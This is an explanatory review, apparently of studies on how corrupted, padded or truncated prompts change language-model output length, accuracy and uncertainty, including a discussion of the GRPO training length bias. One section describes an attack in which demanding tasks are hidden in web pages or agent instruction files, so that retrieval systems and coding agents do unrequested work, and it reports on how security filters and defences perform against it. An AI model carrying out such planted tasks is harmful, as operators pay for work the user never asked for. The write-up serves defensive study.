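| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 0.49 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 0.86 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 0.79 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

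On a set of difficult science questions, the ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.84. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the largest drop in the study, 74 percent, on these questions when each one followed an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The one exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote about 3 percent more on the Olympiad problems when they also followed an unrelated problem.

Most of the reasoning the model left out was checking that would have followed its first proposed answer. In tests with Qwen3-32B on easier maths, the Shakespeare extract shortened the reasoning before that answer by 12 percent and the reasoning after it by 36 percent. To find out why, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model ended its reasoning within the new stretch 21 percent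 of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, it did so 46 percent of the time, and it used "wait", "but" and "alternatively" less often. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text itself must have made stopping more likely.

When models answered without a reasoning stage, their answers did not consistently get longer or shorter. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's answers grew from 925 tokens to 1,162, a ratio of 1.26. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-27B's answers shrank from 1,664 tokens to 1,348, a ratio of 0.81. With reasoning on, the same model's ratio on these problems was 0.47.

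The two studies of irrelevant text don't strictly contradict each other. Rajeev and colleagues counted how many answers grew past a limit, and some answers can grow a great deal while the average falls. The amount of added text is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results, since a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent. The content may matter more, because a suggested answer competes with the numbers in a maths problem in a way that text from a Shakespeare play doesn't.

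In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) report accuracy results that fit this idea. They surrounded maths problems with other problems and found that five open models made more mistakes when the extra problems shared the target problem's topic but needed a different operation. Mixing up the steps of several problems did more damage, lowering maths accuracy from 89.5 to 55.1 percent, although all the facts remained. Their benchmark scores answers only for correctness, so the results don't show whether competing or disordered facts also make answers longer.

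### Text planted to increase output

Someone who controls a web page, document or code repository can hide a demanding task in it. If an application retrieves that text to answer a user's question, its model may also work on the hidden task. The application's operator pays for the extra tokens, most of which may be hidden reasoning. The user can still receive a correct answer, so checking accuracy won't reveal the problem.

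Deliberate attempts to make models do more work predate today's chatbots. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes work by Shumailov and colleagues on "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use far more energy and time. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), these inputs raised both roughly 30-fold on text models. A single input to a commercial translation service increased its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

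Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in a paper first released in February 2025 and since extended to newer systems. They planted tasks in the source text for questions from SQuAD, which come with short passages, and FreshQA, which they paired with much longer web pages. The table covers seven of the nine models:

| Model | SQuAD reasoning tokens, clean | With planted task | Ratio | SQuAD accuracy | FreshQA ratio | FreshQA accuracy |
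|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 100% → 100% | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 | 100% → 100% | 6 | 89% → 87% |
| o3-mini | 140 | 4,900 | 35 | 100% → 100% | 4 | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 | 100% → 99% | 6 | 84% → 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 | 97% → 97% | 13 | 76% → 72% |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 | 97% → 98% | 5 | 78% → 83% |
| Mistral | 260 | 3,490 | 13 | 99% → 98% | 3 | 60% → 60% |

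The 46-fold increase is for reasoning alone. With the visible answer included, o1's output grew about 39-fold, from roughly 190 tokens to 7,480. As with truncated prompts, the ratio is large partly because the normal output is short. The planted task added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on SQuAD, FreshQA and three kinds of longer puzzle, but that increase ranged from 6-fold to 46-fold.

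That near-constant addition of tokens is what you would expect if the model did a second task as well as answering the user's question. The results show that a model may do work its user never requested, but they can't show that damaged prompts make models wordy, because the extra tokens needn't reflect any difficulty with the question.

The planted task didn't have much effect on the longer puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled. Accuracy sometimes fell. Claude 3.7's score on murder mysteries dropped from 80 to 66 percent, though this is a difference of only seven answers out of 50.

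Planted text also affected coding agents, which read files and write programs on a user's behalf. When Kumar and colleagues hid tasks in instruction files that the agents load, reasoning rose 4.3-fold in Codex (running GPT-5.4), 2.8-fold in Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) and 12.7-fold in OpenCode (Kimi K2.6). Every program still passed its tests. The abstract gives a maximum increase of 17-fold, which doesn't match these results.

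The paper's description of Claude Code as the most robust of the three depends on counting only reasoning tokens. Claude Code's other output grew 4.2-fold, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545, compared with 3.7-fold for Codex. The agents had written extra files to solve the planted tasks. Claude Code's other output doubled even when the task was hidden in ordinary code, which increased its reasoning by only about a tenth.

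Newer models haven't become more resistant, at least by total tokens. Under attack, Claude 3.7 used an average of 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900. Without Fable 5's usual length on the same questions, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the attack rather than a general tendency to reason longer.

Other work supports the view that added tasks matter more than added text. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which studies robots that read text in their surroundings, reports that arbitrary text does not reliably lengthen output and that the text has to appear to require more reasoning. *ExtendAttack* disguised characters in HumanEval prompts so that the model had to decode them. This increased the length of o3's responses by over 2.7 times while preserving the meaning of the request. It is the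 nearest thing to a length measurement for altered characters, but ordinary typos don't require this kind of decoding.

### Tested defences

Kumar and colleagues tested the planted tasks on three security filters that look for harmful or manipulative prompts (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard). None flagged the text, which contains nothing harmful in itself.

They then tried cleaning the retrieved material before the reasoning model saw it. In one test GPT-4o removed whatever seemed irrelevant to the user's question, and in another a model paraphrased the material. They used two kinds of planted text, a general version that fits any page and a version tailored to the page's content:

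| Defence | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Ratio to clean text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 1.0 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 5.6 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 1.5 | 40% |

Filtering returned reasoning to its normal length for the tailored text but halved accuracy to 30 percent (the paper's main text gives 40), probably because it removed facts along with the planted task. For the general text, the reasoning stayed long and every answer was wrong, as if the filter had kept the planted task and removed the useful material. Paraphrasing worked better, lowering accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

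These figures need caution. Every accuracy is a multiple of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten questions, and accuracy oddly rose from 60 to 100 percent when the planted task was present. The table also has no result for the tailored text without a defence, so it doesn't show how much either defence reduced the text's effect.

Kumar and colleagues also propose monitoring the reasoning for signs of an unrelated task and limiting reasoning effort in advance. But if software chooses the effort level after reading the retrieved text, an attacker could write text that raises it. They suggest basing the choice on the user's question alone.

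Irrelevant text usually makes models reason too little, and prompting them for maximum effort didn't help much. With such a prompt, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was still 51 percent shorter when the Shakespeare extract was present. Rodionov and colleagues had more success with length by training an Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text. Its reasoning then averaged 2,806 tokens with the extract and 2,869 without. Accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent, so restoring the usual length didn't fully restore the quality of the reasoning. For typos, Zhu and colleagues found that neither spellchecking the prompt nor first asking a model to correct it reliably recovered the lost accuracy.

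## Whether uncertainty makes models write more, and whether longer answers are worse

A common explanation for longer answers is that models write more when they are unsure. Adeyemi suggests this for prompts with deleted words, and the researchers who compared six compression methods suggest something similar for GPT models. In this explanation, damage removes information from the prompt, so the model becomes less certain of the answer and hedges, lists alternatives, repeats the question or adds detail.

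Suppose the intact prompt is "The library opens at 9 on weekdays and 11 on Saturdays. When does it open on Saturday?" The answer is "11." If damage removes "and 11 on Saturdays", an uncertain model could write more in several ways:

| Behaviour | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Hedging | Probably around 9, though it may well be later at the weekend. |
| Listing alternatives | It could be 9, as on weekdays, or perhaps 10 or 11. |
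| Repeating the question | You asked when the library opens on Saturday. The library's opening time on Saturday is 9. |
| Adding detail | 9. Libraries often keep shorter hours at weekends, and many close on public holidays. |

Losing information from the prompt doesn't necessarily make a model write more. The model might still guess with full confidence, or it might be unsure and still give a short answer like "9".

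### The verbosity compensation study

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), a different team from the one that compared compression methods, named this behaviour verbosity compensation and likened it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They call a response verbose if the prompt asked for a concise answer and a shorter one would have conveyed the same meaning. They used only questions with correct answers of one to three words, told the models to answer in a single phrase, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

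They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on five sets of up to 500 questions. They scored responses by recall, the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. The table gives averages over the models:

| Question set | Average source text (words) | Recall, concise | Recall, verbose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (research papers) | 4,120 | 62.8 | 42.4 | 20.3 |
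| LongBench (facts from several passages) | 9,522 | 50.5 | 41.9 | 8.7 |
| NarrativeQA (books and film scripts) | 70,340 | 39.0 | 29.7 | 9.4 |
| NQ30 (answer in the middle of 30 documents) | 3,602 | 54.6 | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions, with the options as hints) | – | 65.8 | 53.1 | 12.7 |

Verbose responses had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, even though extra words can only raise recall. The largest gap was for Llama-3-70B on Qasper, where concise responses scored 55.8 and verbose ones 28.2. Claude 3 Haiku showed the reverse on LongBench, where its concise responses scored 48.9 and its verbose ones 58.0.

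About a third of all responses were verbose, but some of the reported frequencies are wrong or misleading. The abstract gives 50.4 percent for GPT-4, which is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone. GPT-4o's average was 29.4 percent. The reported average for Mistral-7B is 74.2 percent, but its highest rate on any of the five datasets was 63.8 percent.

The "verbose" responses here are also much less wordy than those in Johnson's experiments. On Qasper, Mistral-7B wrote 663 tokens beyond the three-token limit across roughly 320 verbose responses, so these averaged only about five tokens each. One, answering a question about the size of a dataset, was "It is very large". We can't learn much from results like these about why a model would write hundreds of extra tokens. However, Zhang, Das and Zhang found a similar gap in a longer task, planning trips, where Llama-3-8B scored 3.6 when any step of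 its plan ran over ten words and 15.2 when none did.

In the published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which responses were verbose. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 93 of 100 responses. The average recall gap was 8.6 points, down from 12.1 in the preprint, so its size depends partly on how one defines verbosity. The reported frequencies of verbose responses are identical to those in the preprint, even though the definition and the question samples had changed, so they were probably calculated with the old three-token rule.

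### Uncertainty in concise and verbose answers

Zhang, Das and Zhang used two measures of uncertainty to test whether models are more uncertain when their responses are verbose. For three open models, they calculated perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A model that gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.98 has a perplexity of 1.02, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

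For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the answers disagreed. The method treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger connections between more similar ones, and calculates a score from the eigenvalues of the network's graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. The score is roughly the number of different answers, so five samples that all mean "11" would score about 1, and five unrelated ones would score close to 5.

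Uncertainty rose with length for all four models, most sharply at around three tokens. The researchers suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative token stands out, so it picks a safe opening. An opening such as "Average" can't end an answer, so the model has to continue. They illustrate this with the probabilities that Llama-3-8B gave to possible first tokens. Asked how many people took part in a user survey, the model gave "34" a probability of 98 percent and correctly answered "34,432 users". Asked for the average length of some sentences, it gave "Average" 48 percent, a quotation mark 29 percent and "15" only 18 percent. It wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words", but the correct answer was 15.5.

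This would explain a few extra words, but the first token can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the facts. "15" could be a bare number and "Average" the start of a phrase that gives the same answer. A model that split its probability between the two would look uncertain by this measure, even if it would answer correctly either way.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that many uncertainty scores depend on response length, even when their formulas are meant to correct for it. Some of the rise in perplexity could therefore come from a change in length rather than greater uncertainty.

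A later paper, *The First Token Knows* (2026), found only a weak link between first-token confidence and answer length. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to −0.16 for three models, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was correct. On another set, TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

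### What the correlation leaves open

A hard question can make a model both uncertain and wordy without either causing the other. Zhang, Das and Zhang compared concise responses to some questions with verbose responses to others, so the verbose group may simply contain harder questions. When they pooled all 14 models' answers to the same questions, gaps of 6 to 16 points remained, but these could arise if weaker models are both wordier and less accurate than stronger ones.

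The study never compared a damaged prompt with its intact version, but it did cut source texts that were too long for a model's context window, keeping as many sentences from the beginning as would fit. Seven of the models had windows of 8,000 tokens or less, so they received less than a tenth of an average book or script in NarrativeQA. By the study's figures, they gave verbose answers to about 40 percent of those questions, compared with 37 percent for the five models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. On Qasper, where most papers fit into nearly every window, the rates for the same two groups were 47 and 32 percent. Losing most of the text evidently didn't widen the difference between the groups. The groups contain different models, so this is only a rough check, but it doesn't support the idea that missing text makes models wordier.

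*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tests part of the chain more directly. It gave models some questions that didn't specify what they were about, as if someone asked when "the treaty" took effect without naming one. The models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they answered, they mostly did so as if they had the missing information. They were wrong 52 percent of the time, yet only 27 of 471 answers (5.7 percent) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3 percent of the time for these questions and 22.3 percent for fully specified ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correct answers contained a hedge more often for these questions (16.4 percent) than for fully specified ones (8.2 percent).

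*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) counts the characters a response contains beyond a minimal sufficient answer. GPT-5.2's median excess was 190 characters for prompts that call for a brief clarification, 49.5 for factual questions, and 21 for coding requests. That fits the compensation idea, but only four of the ten least wordy entries on its list had their largest excess on clarification prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's excess was 30 characters on those prompts and 155 on coding requests.

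The best evidence for a causal link comes from models' internal states. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared these states on pairs of short prompts that differed in whether they gave rise to a particular kind of uncertainty. For incomplete information, the difference corresponded to words such as "cannot" and "unable", and for ambiguity to "ambiguous". Missing information can therefore leave a recognisable trace before the model answers. The researchers also used words that express doubt and certainty to construct directions for uncertainty, and pushing a model's internal state along these directions could make it hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. These results separately support the step from missing information to uncertainty and the step from uncertainty to hesitation, but ordinary damage to a prompt may not shift the model's state far enough to lengthen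 its answer much.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would vary the damage and measure uncertainty before the model starts to write. The researcher would take questions that the model normally answers correctly and prepare several versions of each prompt. One stays intact, some lose more and more of the facts that the answer requires, and others lose the same number of unimportant words. For each version the researcher measures uncertainty, lets the model answer under a high output cap, and fits the equation

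added length = a + b × added uncertainty + c × amount of information removed.

Both "added" quantities are differences from the intact version of the same question, so the difficulty of the original question cancels out. If uncertainty accounts for the longer answers, b should be positive and c close to zero. A large c would mean that damage lengthens answers in some other way, such as by removing an instruction to be brief. No one appears to have published a study of this kind.

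The choice of uncertainty measure would matter a great deal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. Answers whose tokens had higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. A researcher would need to check that the measure tracks uncertainty in the model under test, and not just indecision about wording. Raising uncertainty directly, with Braun and colleagues' method, would give a second test in which the prompt stays whole.

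Results on damaged prompts suggest that uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. When Adeyemi removed small words, GPT-4o lost accuracy, but its answers hardly changed in length. When Rodionov and colleagues added long passages from Shakespeare, reasoning models became less accurate and their reasoning got shorter. These cases show that a model can do worse on a damaged prompt without writing more. They don't refute the explanation, because a model that is less accurate isn't necessarily less certain.

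### Why wrong answers are often longer

Other studies have also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that checking length alone often detects false answers as well as more sophisticated methods do. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays. For Gemini 3 Flash, a randomly chosen response with a false statement was longer than a randomly chosen response without one about 90 percent of the time.

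Much of the link between length and errors may be simple arithmetic, because a longer response has more places for an error. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's responses that contained a false statement rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth to 85 percent in the longest. A rise that large can happen even if the sentences in longer responses are no worse. If every sentence independently had a 10 percent chance of containing an error, a response of three sentences would contain at least one 27 percent of the time, and a response of 18 sentences 85 percent of the time. The researchers also found that the uncertainty measures they tested had no consistent relationship with length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that uncertainty produces the longer responses.

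Errors also lead to further errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) kept the prompt fixed, changed earlier statements in an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had the model regenerate a later statement. The share of correct earlier statements strongly affected whether the new one was correct. A model that misreads a damaged prompt in its first sentence may therefore get worse as it continues.

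Longer answers aren't always worse. On the difficult Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. For most of the other models, length had no detectable relationship with correctness.

In very short answers, the extra words seem to make little difference. Zhang, Das and Zhang cut Llama-3-8B's verbose responses on Qasper to their first four tokens, and recall fell only from 44.9 to 43.1. If the correct answer wasn't in the first few tokens, it rarely appeared later in the response.

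### When more text helps

Longer reasoning can raise accuracy on problems that have a solution. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models maths problems with 31 different instructions about how to answer. These are some of GPT-4o's results on one set:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer. | 10 | 42% |
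| Do not use proper grammar. | 189 | 79% |
| Be concise. | 415 | 80% |
| Think step-by-step. | 586 | 81% |

Nearly all the gain came with the first couple of hundred tokens. To explain such results, Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a token complexity, τ, the minimum number of tokens that a particular model needs to solve it. If t is the length of the response, the model is

correct if t ≥ τ, and wrong if t < τ.

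For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one competition problem, τ was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 instructions gave results consistent with that threshold. Across all the models and problem sets, the rule classified about 90 to 97 percent of responses correctly. Lee and colleagues chose each question's threshold to fit the same responses, which makes this accuracy less impressive. Any low enough threshold also fits a question that the model always solves.

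Token complexity, the minimum number of tokens a model needs to answer a question correctly, helps explain why longer reasoning can improve answers even though wrong answers are often longer. Suppose an easy question needs 20 tokens and a hard one needs 500. A model that writes 50 tokens for the first and 300 for the second gets only the longer answer wrong. Comparing the two answers makes length look harmful, but the model failed the hard question because it wrote too little. Lee and colleagues found that, whatever instruction it was given, GPT-4o wrote more on average for problems it couldn't solve without working through them.

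However, damage can make extra reasoning useless. Lee and colleagues assign infinite token complexity to a question if none of a model's responses solves it. A maths problem missing a necessary number fits this definition, and Fan and colleagues observed reasoning loops that show how many tokens a model can use on such a problem. If the damage only makes the facts harder to read, some extra reasoning may recover the answer. Lee and colleagues tested only maths, so the thresholds may not carry over to other kinds of task.

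More text can also help when a request has several possible meanings. Someone who asks how to change the battery may mean the one in a car key or the one in the car. If the two are equally likely, a model that picks one without saying so will be wrong half the time, while a short answer to each saves the user from asking again. Zhang, Das and Zhang acknowledge in their published version that extra words can be useful for confirmation or context. The three-token rule counts every such answer as verbose, even when the extra words help.

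A moderate amount of explanation also seems to help people notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether a model's answers were right. When an answer was wrong, they had an estimated 54 percent chance of recognizing that if it was medium length, compared with 25 percent if it was short and 31 percent if long.

### Length as a warning signal

Even if uncertainty doesn't cause length, an unusually long answer may still be a useful warning. Zhang, Das and Zhang built a cascade on this idea. The system first asks a cheap, weak model. If the response has three tokens or fewer, the user receives it. If the response is longer, the system discards it and asks a stronger model. These are the shares of verbose responses on Qasper:

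| Weak model → strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → GPT-4o | 63.8% | 31.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3-8B → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4% | 22.4% | 15.8% |

The abstract gives 16.16 percent for the first pair on Qasper, but that is the pair's average over all five question sets. The cascade does better than either model alone because its final response is verbose only if both models are verbose on the same question. Both were verbose more often than chance would predict in 13 of the 15 combinations of model pair and question set. On NQ30, for example, Gemma-2-9B was verbose on 27.1 percent of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 12.0 percent. If the two rates were independent, both models would have been verbose on about 3.2 percent of questions, but they were both verbose on 8.3 percent. Something about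 the question, perhaps its difficulty, seems to make both models write longer answers.

In a version that lets the operator control how many questions go to the stronger model, the cascade scored higher than choosing randomly between the models at the same cost. It also scored higher than a system that sent the stronger model the questions whose responses had the highest perplexity. Part of this advantage comes from the F1 score the researchers used, which penalises words that aren't in the correct answer. A system that selects for short responses therefore gains even when the longer one was also right.

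False alarms make the cascade more expensive. Suppose a Qasper prompt has 5,500 tokens, which is reasonable for the dataset's average paper. At the prices the researchers list, reading 1,000 such prompts costs about $0.94 with Mistral-7B and $27.50 with GPT-4o. The cascade sends 638 of them on to GPT-4o, which brings its total cost to about $18.50. Mistral-7B's verbose responses had a recall of 43 percent. If that is treated as the share that were already correct, about 270 of those prompts were false alarms, and they cost around $7.50. The cascade also misses errors because it never checks Mistral-7B's concise responses, which had a recall of only 66 percent.

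Hedging gives a similar trade-off. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If a system flagged every hedged answer, 36 percent of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss the three-quarters of wrong answers that contained no hedge.

A signal can also predict errors well without improving the final answers. In Althoubi's tests on five benchmarks, output length was sometimes a strong indicator of correctness. But when he used confidence signals to weight the votes among repeated answers to the same question, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a simple majority vote.

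The cascade has a more basic limitation when prompts are damaged, because the stronger model receives the same prompt as the weaker one and can't recover a fact that compression has deleted. A system that still has the original prompt could send that instead when an answer is long.

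## Lost length instructions, training incentives and failure to stop

A damaged prompt can lead to a longer answer for reasons other than uncertainty. The damage may have removed an instruction to be brief, or training may have made the model's failed answers long. The model may also have started to repeat itself, which makes it less likely to stop. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer, but they predict different kinds of text and call for different remedies.

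### A lost order to be brief

Johnson's MBPP template tells the model "Only provide the code" at words 9 to 12, so a deep cut removes this order along with the task. In a 30-word prompt, "Task:" is word 13, the task itself takes up words 14 to 29, and "Code:" is word 30. The table shows what each cut would leave, next to the average answer lengths reported for DeepSeek-Chat:

| r | Words kept | Order to be brief | Task words kept | Average answer (tokens) |
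|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | Whole | 16 of 16 | 18.1 |
| 0.7 | 21 | Whole | 8 of 16 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 15 | Whole | 2 of 16 | 298.4 |
| 0.3 | 9 | Only the word "Only" | 0 of 16 | 1,020.4 |

At r = 0.5, the prompt keeps the order but loses nearly all of the task, and answers are 16 times as long as for the whole prompt, so losing the order can't have caused that increase. At r = 0.3, the prompt loses the order and just two more words of the task, and the average answer length more than triples. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that both losses matter.

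Which cut matters more depends on whether you count added tokens or ratios. Cutting the prompt to half adds 280 tokens, and the deeper cut adds another 722. The first increase is 16.5-fold and the second is 3.4-fold, though the output cap may have held down the second. An increase of about 3.4-fold wouldn't be surprising from a lost instruction alone. When Poddar and colleagues added "Only provide the minimal answer" to whole questions, answers became about 60 percent shorter. If the same held here, removing the instruction would make answers 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as long.

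Lost length instructions can't explain every increase. The HumanEval prompt that Johnson prints contains no length instruction, yet DeepSeek's answers on that benchmark grew 5.2-fold. Reasoning models also write more when a question is missing a premise, even though all its instructions are intact.

The MBPP figures also don't prove that the instruction to be brief had any effect. The deeper cut also removes "Task:" and the first words after it, which at least show that a task was supposed to follow. Some prompts may also have lost part of the instruction at r = 0.5, since keeping half the words preserves all of the first 12 only if the prompt has at least 24. Johnson's example has 21, and its first half ends at "Only provide". His average of 30 is a count of tokens, which can include punctuation marks, so many prompts probably had fewer than 30 words. If the system prompt also asked for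 short answers, the model was still told to be brief after every cut. The figures also come from a results table that is inconsistent in several places.

### Restoring one part at a time

An ablation, an experiment that removes or restores one part at a time, could separate the two losses. It would start from the fragment left at r = 0.3, tidied up to end at a full stop, and add back the order, the task or both:

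| Restored | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Write a Python function to solve this task. |
| Order only | Write a Python function to solve this task. Only provide the code. |
| Task only | Write a Python function to solve this task. Task: Reverse a list of numbers. |
| Both | Write a Python function to solve this task. Only provide the code. Task: Reverse a list of numbers. |

If answers grow mainly because the length instruction is lost, restoring it should shorten them sharply even while the task is still missing. If the lost task is the main cause, restoring the task should have that effect. Either part may also be enough on its own to keep answers short, in which case they run on only when both are missing.

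An order to provide nothing but code might even lengthen the answer when the prompt contains no task. A sensible reply to such a fragment is "What task?", which takes only a few tokens. The order discourages that reply, and the model may invent a program instead.

Two of the four prompts contain no task, so they would be identical for every problem in the benchmark. A researcher would need many differently worded openings and orders to avoid testing the same sentence fifty times. The output cap should be high, and the system prompt should not mention length. Adding a neutral sentence as long as the order, such as "This is an exercise", would test whether any change comes from the order's meaning or just from four extra words.

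### Reward models and length

Training could favour long answers in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) is an early study of how length and reward correlate in RLHF.

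A common formula for the reward model gives the probability that people choose answer A over answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher. The language model can then gain reward by adding text that doesn't improve the answer.

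A general bias of this kind wouldn't necessarily change the output expansion ratio. If training doubles the answer to the whole prompt from 20 tokens to 40 and the answer to the damaged prompt from 200 to 400, the ratio is still 10. To raise the ratio, the bias would have to lengthen answers to damaged prompts by a larger factor. That could happen if the reward model's scores depend more on length when the prompt is too unclear to show which answer is better, but this is speculation.

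### A weaker penalty for long wrong answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, has a more specific flaw. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, and in the simplest case a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

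Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO weights each token's update by the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

Take a group with two correct answers and two wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives both wrong answers an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the penalties are:

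| Wrong answer | Penalty per token in GRPO | Penalty per token without dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1/100 = 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 1 |

GRPO divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages the short wrong answer more strongly, and over many rounds the model's wrong answers can get longer. Among correct answers, training favors the short ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement.

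The bias arises only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, each reward equals the average, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An unanswerable training question, such as one with a missing premise, would therefore not teach the model to write more through this bias, and the habit would have to come from questions the model sometimes solves.

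Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with each method. Answers grew longer under both as the model improved, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote substantially shorter wrong answers.

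Some of the long-winded style also predates reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used that model to train R1-Zero, its first model to learn reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but responses with them weren't necessarily more accurate.

### Later tests and fixes

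Several later papers found or inferred the same bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared a simpler form of training that used only correct answers with one that also used wrong answers. Including wrong answers led to longer outputs, as expected if the weak penalty on long wrong answers increases length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training questions should increase length the most, because they produce more wrong answers, and that the pressure toward longer answers should last until the model solves most of those questions.

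The size of this effect in practice is less clear. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths for 100 GSM8K questions before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295, or 5 percent, while correct ones stayed at 212. A model that does well on GSM8K gives few wrong answers to 100 questions, so this small change may be partly due to chance. Longer training could have a larger effect.

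*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is "not very significant", because the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They don't balance in GSPO, a related method that excludes far more of the tokens in each update. The remaining tokens come mostly from correct answers, so the model's answers get steadily shorter. Dividing by length can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them.

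Anyone training a model can now avoid the problem. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out the formula for DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens with the same advantage carry the same weight however long their answers are. The paper found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones in a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's own formula. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), has since added Dr. GRPO and lists seven other methods that don't divide by length. Removing the bias need not change other findings. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same performance trends.

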